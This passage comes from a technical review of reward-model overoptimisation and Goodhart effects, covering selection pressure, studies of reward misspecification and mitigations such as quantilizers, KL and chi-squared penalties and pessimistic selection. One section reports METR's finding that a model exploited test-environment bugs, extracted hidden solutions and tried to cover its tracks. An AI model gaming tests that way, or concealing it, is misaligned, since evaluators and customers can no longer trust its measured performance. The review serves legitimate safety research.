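Û = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is true quality, s is a spurious feature that raters rewarded, and α between 0 and 1 measures how well the reward is aligned. Training with a KL penalty of strength β ideally multiplies the probability of each output by exp(Û/β), so outputs of quality q as a group gain a factor of

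exp(αq/β) · m(q),

where m(q) is the average of exp((1 − α)s/β) over the original outputs of that quality.

If s is independent of q, then m(q) is the same at every quality and cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled. Training then has the same effect on quality as training on q alone with a larger penalty, β/α. This requires the average m to be finite, which it isn't if s is heavy-tailed. If s is more common among poor outputs, m(q) raises their probability relative to better ones, and the effect grows as β shrinks.

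An example shows the difference. Half of the outputs are good (q = 1), half are bad (q = 0), and α = 0.4. The spurious feature is a confident tone, with s = 1 for outputs that have it and s = 0 for the rest. The table gives the share of good outputs after training.

| β | Tone in 10% of good and 10% of bad outputs | Tone in 10% of bad outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 72% |
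| 0.1 | 98% | 57% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 15% |

The reward gives tone more weight than quality in both columns. If the confident tone is spread evenly across good and bad outputs, this flaw only slows training. If only bad outputs have that tone, training on the same reward helps at first but eventually gives worse results than no training.

Gans's formula doesn't settle the forum dispute, because any reward can be written in this form if s is defined as whatever is left over. But it replaces a vague question about noise with a question about m(q), which a designer could estimate from labelled outputs. Gans adds that the relation between q and s may change between the preference data and deployment, which would make any estimate from the preference data out of date.

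### Is harm the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a regime in which more optimisation lowers true utility is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. According to the paper, avoiding this regime requires the proxy error to have a thinner tail than true utility. This is unlikely when people's preferences are complex, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Since nobody can tell in advance where more optimisation will start to lower true utility, the paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

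The premise that training yields an imperfect model of an imperfect objective is hard to dispute, but the comparison of tails is weaker support for the conclusion. If the errors are independent of U, their tail doesn't have to be thinner than U's for selection to be harmless. A bounded U, for example, has a thinner tail than any normal error, yet selection with independent normal errors never lowers expected utility.

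Without independence, an error with a thinner upper tail than U doesn't guarantee that high-scoring candidates are good either. Suppose U can be arbitrarily high but never below −1, and the proxy is −U. The error e is then −2U, which never exceeds 2, so its upper tail is thinner than U's. Yet the highest-scoring candidates are the worst ones. This proxy is absurd, but it shows that comparing the tails of U and e doesn't account for how the two are related.

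Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover only specific families of distributions. To treat the theorems' conclusion as the default, they would need some evidence about which kinds of dependence training tends to produce. The number of unconstrained dimensions suggests that large errors are possible, but not that poor candidates receive more of the large positive errors than good ones do, or that an optimiser reaches those errors at the pressure developers use. They also treat strong training as keeping only the top-scoring fraction of possible models, which real training may not find.

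They also rely on ignorance about which regime a system is in, but that ignorance is no more evidence for the harmful regime than for the harmless one. It can still be a reason for caution, because a designer who wrongly stops early loses some quality, while one who wrongly continues may lose much more. This reason holds even if harm is not the default. It is weaker for tasks such as coding, where designers can check samples of the output to see whether true utility has begun to fall.

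### What would settle it

Independence is awkward to test directly because whether the error e is independent of true utility U depends on the proxy's scale. Stretching the top of that scale changes e for every high-scoring candidate and can create or remove a dependence on U, but best-of-n still picks the same candidate. How well selection works depends on whether good candidates are more likely than bad ones to score above a given cut-off.

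To find out, a designer can label a few thousand outputs by true utility, group them by that label, and plot the share of each group that scores above each cut-off. If better candidates are at least as likely as worse ones to clear every cut-off, selection can't do worse than a random draw, whether or not the errors are independent. If the curves cross, harder selection may eventually do harm. In the example with unequal variances, the curves cross at a score of 2, and bad candidates are more likely than good ones to clear any cut-off above that.

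Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of low-quality outputs that score above each threshold. If the errors are independent of true utility, a line that keeps getting steeper suggests a roughly normal tail, a straight line suggests an exponential tail, and a line that flattens out suggests a heavy tail.

Randomly chosen outputs rarely include any with extreme proxy scores, but scoring takes little effort. A designer could score a million outputs, then label the top thousand and another thousand chosen at random. Suppose that 70% of the random outputs are acceptable but only 40% of the top ones are. No independent error could produce that gap, however heavy its tail, so this result would refute independence for that proxy and generator. If 75% of the top outputs were acceptable, selection would be helping at that selection pressure, but the error might still depend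 on true utility.

The result would apply only to the outputs of that generator. Training on the proxy produces new outputs, and people or systems that know the proxy may design outputs to exploit it, so the designer would have to repeat the test on these new outputs. The labels also have to come from a source that doesn't share the proxy's mistakes.

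## What has been measured in AI systems

The three views also differ on how often a real proxy ranks a bad candidate first. To measure this, researchers need a set of candidates, a proxy, a known amount of selection pressure and a stand-in for true utility that they can compute for every candidate. As the stand-in, they have used a reward function written for a simulator, the score of a larger reward model, or a check of whether an answer is right. The share of proxies that fail varies widely between these studies, so it matters which stand-in each one used.

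### Simulators with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in simulators of road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine pairs of reward functions for these tasks, each consisting of a proxy that the agent learned from and a second function that served as true utility. The candidates were policies. They used the size of the agent's neural network as their main measure of selection pressure, because a larger network can represent more policies, and varied it by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

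As the networks grew, true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those five it fell suddenly, at a size where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

| Flaw in the proxy | Number of proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right features, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different features for the same aim | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right feature, measured in only part of the system | 1 | 1 | 1 |

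The first row fits the budget model, in which moderately wrong weights do little harm, but nine proxies are too few to confirm the model. The results also can't show how common failure is outside the laboratory, because the researchers designed the proxies' flaws themselves.

One of the sudden falls in true reward happened on a simulated motorway. True reward depended on average commute time, but the proxy used average speed instead. Agents with small networks learned to merge onto the motorway while slowing the other cars only slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their own cars before the merge. The cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, and they far outnumbered the stopped cars, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the stopped cars never arrived.

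In the motorway example, the proxy and true reward were negatively correlated, so checking their overall agreement would have revealed the problem. But Pan and colleagues also found cases where true reward fell even though the correlation was strongly positive. The correlation was still high for fully trained agents, but usually lower than for agents early in training, so a designer who had measured it on early agents would have been too optimistic about the proxy.

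The count of five also depends on how the researchers measured pressure. One proxy they list as harmless, for an Atari game, undervalues smooth movement. But when they trained an agent on such a proxy for longer, true reward rose and then fell.

### A larger reward model as the judge

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every level of selection pressure, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced the human raters with a large reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels and served as the proxies. The candidates were answers from a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, and selection pressure was applied through best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

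As the pressure increased, the average gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and set the original model's average gold score to zero. The fitted curves are

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α measures the initial gain and β how quickly errors eat into it. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the original model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

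By the same formulas, the gain from best-of-n over a random draw peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain disappears at four times the divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at log d = α/β, which is e², or about 7.4, times the divergence of the peak.

Suppose that best-of-n peaks at n = 100, where the divergence is about 3.6. At n = 60,000 the formula still gives 56% of the peak gain, and the gain reaches zero only at about n = 5 million. Between the peak and that point, regret would grow, but selection would still do better than a random draw. Taken literally, both curves then fall below zero and keep falling, as people who expect fixed proxies to do harm would predict, though no finite experiment can confirm that the fall has no limit.

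Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not have produced the fall from the peak. The paper concludes that either the errors had another distribution or some other mechanism caused the fall.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger, 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The similar peak is somewhat surprising, since one might expect a more capable model to find the proxy's errors sooner.

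### Other shapes of curve

Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with small, publicly available models and did not always find a rise and then a fall. The candidates came from an existing dataset in which a language model with 1.4 billion parameters had answered each of 1,000 prompts 12,600 times. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the gold scores. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on four amounts of data, from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without random errors in a quarter of the labels. They trained four proxies for each combination, 32 in total, and applied them to 800 of the prompts.

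Under some proxies, the gold score rose and then fell as n increased. Under others it fell from the start, and in some runs it fell or stayed flat before rising at large n. Wrong labels and smaller training sets made the rise and fall more pronounced, but a larger training set did not guarantee improvement. Khalaf and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that with more data a proxy's errors may appear early, so the gold score declines immediately. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that more data gives better gold scores.

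The best-of-n formula can produce all of these shapes if its coefficients can be negative. For example, when α and β are both negative, the gold score falls and then rises. The newer results may therefore fit the formula, but they show that a designer can't assume the signs of α and β. Khalaf and colleagues present the runs as curves and don't count how many have each shape, so it is unclear how often each one occurs.

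They also ran a simpler test with 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They treated a reward model's scores as true utility and made a proxy by reversing the order of the top 5% to 20% of summaries. Selection with this proxy raised true utility and then lowered it. Because the researchers introduced the defect themselves, the test confirms the effect of such a defect but does not measure how often reward models have one.

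### Right and wrong answers

For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer, so the stand-in doesn't have to be another reward model. Gui and colleagues used a public collection of answers by four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024. It has 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts in each of five tasks:

- competition mathematics (MATH),
- graduate-level science questions (GPQA),
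- multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU-Pro),
- short Python programs (MBPP+), and
- instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval).

Gui and colleagues used 13 reward models as proxies on five tasks, giving 65 combinations. For each combination, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring of the 32 answers with the share among all 32. The top four had a lower share in only six combinations, all on MBPP+.

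| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Top four minus average | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

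The last column compares shares of correct answers. With Starling, for instance, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than picking one at random. The problem also affected a large model, Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters.

Failures occurred in 9% of all combinations, but in almost half of those on programming and none of those on the other four tasks. For Eurus, Nemotron, InternLM2 7B and Starling, the loss also appeared on prompts that the researchers had not used to find it, and remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The evidence for the other two is weaker. Defining the top as the two highest-scoring answers adds one failure, on GPQA, and defining it as the highest eight removes the one for Eurus.

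Four of these six reward models rank more pairs of programs wrongly than correctly, and the other two do little better than chance. A designer who ran an ordinary check of pairwise accuracy on programming would have seen the problem in all six. The same check would not reveal the flaw in a proxy that ranks 999 candidates perfectly but puts the worst one first, because that proxy still ranks almost every pair correctly.

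The highest-scoring incorrect programs were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs. They were also more likely to parse without errors, include a description of the main function and have an explanation outside the code, but less likely to contain examples or tests. Gui and colleagues caution that these features correlate with high scores but may not cause them. The features resemble the authoritative tone and tidy formatting that other reward models have learned to score highly.

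The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, the four that Eurus scored highest were correct more often than average, by 0.130. Among programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were correct less often than average, by 0.127, and the loss at n = 32 was 0.178. The other five reward models in the table also helped with some generators and failed with others, so a developer can't certify a reward model for programming in general.

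To check the method, Gui and colleagues also tested a deliberately crude rule that rewards verbosity. Its top four answers were worse than average on all five tasks. The method can therefore detect failures outside programming, and the learned reward models passed there because their top answers were better.

### One failure in mathematics

The collection has only 32 answers per prompt, so Gui and colleagues generated more answers per problem. A 7-billion-parameter language model wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and each of 1,319 easier problems in GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer, once with the question and once without. Only one of the 16 resulting conditions showed a statistically supported fall in correctness by n = 256.

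When Tulu 3 8B, a reward model, scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions, correctness peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 0.060 at n = 256 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.088). When it scored the same answers with the questions, there was no clear fall. To find the cause, Gui and colleagues then tried two more versions. In one, they replaced the question with a note saying it had been omitted, and in the other, they paired each answer with the wrong question.

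| What Tulu saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Top 1% minus average | Best n | Fall by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005, not significant |
| Answer alone | 58.1% | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| Note in place of the question | 69.8% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008, not significant |
| Wrong question | 61.3% | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010, not significant |

The missing question can't fully explain the failure, because the version with the note also lacked the question and ranked the answers almost as well as the full version. The answer-only version also presented the answer as though a user had written it, whereas the reward model normally scores text in the assistant's role. This change of role is an obvious possible cause, though the experiment didn't test it separately. Whatever the cause, the failure came from using a reward model in an unusual format, so it is weak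 evidence about best-of-n selection on mathematics under normal conditions.

Part of the fall may be due to formatting rather than worse mathematics. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if a program could extract it from a marked box and match it exactly to the known answer. In the failing condition, the top 1% of answers were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average and had a marked box 2.6 points less often than the rest. Some of them may therefore have contained the right result outside a marked box.

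These results are consistent with the earlier curves, in which the benefits of selection faded when measured by a gold model, though they seem much more reassuring. *Scaling Laws* follows selection up to n = 60,000, and a curve that peaks at n = 1,000 would look like a steady gain in a pool of 256. Gui and colleagues' results show that most of these proxies were safe at the values of n they tested, which is also the range many designers would use.

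### Do reward models have heavy tails?

If the size of extreme errors decides the outcome, we need to know how the errors of real reward models are distributed. Kwa and colleagues looked for evidence of heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, a small one with 1.4 billion parameters and the same Starling 7B that later failed on MBPP+. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a language model were close to normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. The small model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens (words or parts of words) also looked normally distributed. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, because one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail.

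Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored about 2.2, and its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 from the original model, as much as best-of-n with n = 1.7 million, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Such a policy could not use a rare, enormous score to raise its average substantially while staying close to the original model, as it could if the scores were heavy-tailed.

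But light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. A score is the sum of true utility and error, and two heavy-tailed quantities could cancel, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. They also note that the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and that error and utility are probably not independent in practice. Without independence, light tails don't guarantee that selection helps.

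Starling's scores for ordinary text looked normal, for example, yet selecting Python programs by its scores was worse than picking at random. The two studies used different texts, so its scores for programs might have a different shape. Gui and colleagues tested the question more directly. Across all 65 combinations, they used the spread of the top scores to predict where a smaller n would help, and the predictions were no better than guessing. Predictions from pairwise accuracy were much better. On this evidence, how a reward model ranks right and wrong answers matters more than the shape of its scores, at least for pools of 32.

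### Choosing a model by its benchmark score

When developers or customers compare finished models, they have few candidates, but each has been trained at length and can influence the test itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR normally reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.

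METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, then tried to cover its tracks. R&D World gives the time horizon under three ways of scoring these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
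|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. The suite has over 100 tasks, and the longest take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A horizon of 270 hours therefore extrapolates far beyond the tasks METR gave the model. The estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks, and METR lost the data for several of them when it discarded the cheating attempts.

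The scoring rule also changes how the model compares with others. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol appears far ahead. A customer who wanted the model with the longest horizon could choose a different one under each rule.

Here the automatic pass mark is the proxy, and METR's judgement that a success was honest is the stand-in for true utility. The 11.3-hour figure could be too high, because any cheating METR didn't detect still counts as success. It could also be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. This result covers one model and doesn't show that anyone chose a worse model because of it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

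Benchmark tests can also reject correct answers. Suppose a coding benchmark rejects 15% of correct programs because they solve the problem in a way the test's author didn't expect. A model that solves 70% of the problems would score 59.5%. A weaker model that solves 65%, but imitates reference solutions it learned in training, might have none of its correct programs rejected and score 65%. A developer who selects by this benchmark would then release the weaker model.

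### How far the stand-ins can be trusted

Wahi calls true reward an idealisation and recommends that a study state what its independent evaluation actually measures. This applies even in a simulator, where researchers can compute true reward exactly but still have to choose what counts as true reward. In the diabetes task, the proxy is a patient's health risk and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment. Agents with larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the total cost rose. Pan and colleagues count this as one of their five failures, taking the viewpoint of a patient who can't afford the treatment, though a patient who cares more about health would call it a success.

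A gold reward model may share some of the proxies' mistakes, especially if the proxies learned from its labels, so experiments that rely on it may miss failures that people would notice.

A program that checks answers makes other kinds of mistakes. Suppose it rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, regardless of their proxy scores. If the true share of correct answers is V, the measured share is

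b + (1 − a − b)V.

Every measured gain or loss from selection then equals the real one multiplied by 1 − a − b, and keeps the same direction as long as a + b is below 1. With a = 0.2 and b = 0, a real fall of 0.060 would appear as 0.048. But if the checker makes more mistakes on high-scoring answers, those mistakes can hide a real fall or create a false one. The missing boxes in the Tulu experiment could have created a false fall.

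Mistakes in the labels can also damage the system a designer is trying to improve. In Wahi's production system, corrupted labels led the prompt search to remove correct rules about compliance. The search was optimising agreement with the labels, and removing those rules raised its score.

All of the pools are also finite, so they can miss rare defects that a larger search would find. The MBPP+ data contain about 16,000 programs, so if a disastrous program turned up once in 100,000 draws, there would be an 85% chance that the data didn't include one. The experiments with gold reward models used larger pools, which allow a test at higher selection pressure, but only against another reward model's scores.

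The most dependable stand-ins for true utility also come from mathematics and code. None of these studies covers work such as research plans, where labels are hardest to get.

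## Whether weaker or more cautious selection repairs the choice

Designers who have only a flawed proxy can still make selection weaker or more cautious by choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates, penalising unusual ones, or stopping optimisation early. Researchers disagree on how much these methods help, because each method's guarantee depends on an assumption about the proxy's errors, and checking that assumption usually takes some knowledge of true utility.

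### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer ranks the candidates in a base distribution by Û and draws one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to base probability. With q = 1 it is a random draw from the whole base distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches the argmax. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule, and *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where she worked, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser when the base distribution reflects what people would do.

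Suppose each candidate a does some harm c(a), never negative, that the proxy may ignore. Let D(a) be its base probability and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. A candidate inside the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q, one on the boundary has at most that, and the rest have zero. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every candidate, and summing over candidates gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by score. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a random draw from the whole distribution, even if the designers don't know which candidates are harmful. Suppose the base distribution consists of plans that people might write, and one plan in 10,000 would cause a disaster. If the disastrous plans score highest, choosing the top-scoring plan always selects one of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 selects one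 at most 1% of the time, which is 100 times the base rate. With q = 0.0001, the bound is 100%, so it no longer rules out a disastrous choice every time.

Best-of-n has a similar limit. A candidate a must be among the n draws to win, and the probability of that is at most n·D(a), so best-of-100 also raises expected harm at most a hundredfold. Taylor proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest average Û of any rule with the same limit. But the forum post *When to use quantilization* points out that penalizing unusual actions and then taking the argmax over all actions has no such limit, because the rule can still put all its probability on one harmful action.

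In Wahi's five-output example, quantilizers give these averages:

| q | Limit on harm, relative to a random draw | Average Û | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.600 | 0.617 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.826 | 0.793 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.852 | 0.685 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 0.930 | 0.363 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.960 | 0.250 |

The quantilizer does better at q = 0.2 than best-of-n at any n, since best-of-n peaked at 0.680, but at q = 0.01 it does worse than a random draw. The scores don't show where to stop lowering q, because average Û keeps rising as q falls.

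MIRI also notes that the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and that quantilizers behave poorly when they make decisions repeatedly. If each of ten decisions uses q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution, so the limit gives little protection against a disaster that requires a particular combination of actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions but assumes that costs are independent.

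### When the proxy undervalues some candidates

The harm bound leads to a guarantee about U if the proxy never scores a candidate too low. If the proxy's average overestimate under the base distribution is also at most k, then the quantilizer's average U is at least its average Û minus k/q (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*).

If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this guarantee equals 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k). The earlier proxy with a worthless top 1% has k ≈ 0.01, so the best q is about 0.14. At that q the guarantee is 0.86, which the quantilizer achieves exactly, while best-of-n achieves 0.81 at its best n. To find the best q, a designer needs to know k but not which outputs are worthless.

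The guarantee fails if the proxy can also undervalue candidates without limit. Suppose the base distribution includes a rare disaster and an equally rare breakthrough, with effects that cancel on average. A quantilizer might keep the disaster in its top fraction and discard the breakthrough. Carey proves that when both overestimates and underestimates are unlimited, only imitation, which draws from the base distribution itself, has any guarantee. When only overestimates are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or the full argmax. *When to use quantilization* argues that both kinds of error are unlimited for a fully general, autonomous AI, since its actions could have enormous good or bad effects.

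Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In one, the proxy for a hopping robot's progress was how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than proxy-maximising agents in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines is therefore too generous. Quantilizing didn't improve on imitation in the pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. A shortage of data may partly explain this, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is only about four games.

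### KL penalties and heavy-tailed scores

Developers who train language models usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty, assuming that a policy close to the original can't exploit the proxy much. Kwa and colleagues prove that this assumption fails if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the original model. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average proxy score above the target and a divergence below the limit.

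To construct one, choose a high score t and raise the chance of scoring above t to c/t, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. These outputs score at least t, so they raise the average score by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log((c/t) / P(Û > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty falls to zero as t rises. In the table, c = 10, and scores whose chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ are compared with scores whose chance is e^(−t).

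| t | New chance of a score above t | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If true utility U is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the original model can't have a much higher average U. Its score can therefore rise without limit with almost no gain in U. This holds even if the error isn't independent of U.

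Training might not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case U might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed cap on KL divergence, and expect U to end up close to where it began. Bounding the score removes the problem but can create another. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

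When the error is normal and independent of U, it cancels out, as in Gans's formula, so true utility rises as much under the penalty as it would with a perfect score and the same penalty strength β. Kwa and colleagues state that the average of an unbounded U grows without limit as β shrinks, for any light-tailed independent error. This claim is too broad, because with exponential errors the penalised objective has no maximum once β falls below the errors' scale.

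### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward equal to −U doesn't qualify, because its correlation with U is negative. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true utility than the base policy. Because hacking requires a positive loss against this baseline, a policy can have large regret without counting as hacking.

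Their remedy replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average over the base distribution of (ratio − 1)², where the ratio is the new probability divided by the old one. For any policy that visits only what the base policy sometimes visits,

gain in U ≥ (1/r) · (gain in Û − √((1 − r²)·χ²)),

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy.

The proof starts by standardising both rewards and writing Û as rU + √(1 − r²)·w, where w is the part of the proxy uncorrelated with U. Under the base policy, w has mean 0 and variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can raise the average of w by at most √χ², so w can add at most √(1 − r²)·√χ² to the average of Û. Any gain in Û beyond that must come from U.

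The bound requires only that both rewards have finite variance, not that errors are independent or light-tailed. It also excludes the policies in the KL example. The policy with t = 1,000 has a KL divergence of only 0.15, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

The bound also applies to best-of-n, for which χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If scores are normal, it guarantees these gains in U:

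| Correlation r | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | −0.50 | −7.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.71 | −0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.26 | 1.53 |

A negative entry means the bound can't rule out a loss, not that a loss is likely. If U and Û were jointly normal with r = 0.9, best-of-100 would gain about 2.26. The bound is much lower because it has to hold for every possible relation between U and Û with that correlation.

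For training, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract λ√χ² from the average proxy reward, where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). They penalize changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time took blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

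Their experiments used a small grid world, three simulators from Pan and colleagues' study, and a language model with a larger reward model as the judge. The table shows the median true reward at each penalty's best strength, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
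| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse in every task. The chi-squared penalty recovered 86% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the diabetes task, but only 11% in the epidemic task. For the language model, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL was small compared with the variation between runs. Choosing the best strength for each penalty required the true reward, so a designer without access to U might do less well.

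Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement over the base policy. To apply it, designers need an estimate of r, which means measuring U on a sample of the base policy's behaviour. The paper's method also has to estimate χ², using a separate neural network.

### Pessimism about unusual answers

A system that selects among samples can be cautious in a similar way without any training. Suppose designers know only the proxy's mean squared error under the base distribution, ε². A candidate a with base probability D(a) and proxy error e(a) contributes D(a)·e(a)² to that average, so the size of its error can't exceed ε/√D(a), a limit that is looser for rarer candidates.

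In Wahi's example ε is about 0.126. Subtracting the largest possible error from each score gives:

| Candidate | Û | Largest possible error | Pessimistic score | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| E | 1.00 | 1.78 | −0.78 | 0.10 |

C, the truly best output, has the highest pessimistic score. Pessimism works here because the base distribution produces C fairly often. If E's true utility had been 1.00, the same rule could still have chosen C and missed the better output.

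*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) analyses best-of-n in terms of coverage and proposes a rule called inference-time pessimism. The rule keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the base distribution, and adding candidates never makes its result worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that the rule is too conservative in practice because it penalises all unusual answers equally, including good ones.

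Their alternative lowers the score of each answer separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike the typical ones, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score. The rule picks the candidate with the highest adjusted score. Training the network takes no labels, only prompts and the generator's own answers.

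Yu and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 candidates per problem. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and pessimism | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
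| Pessimism alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

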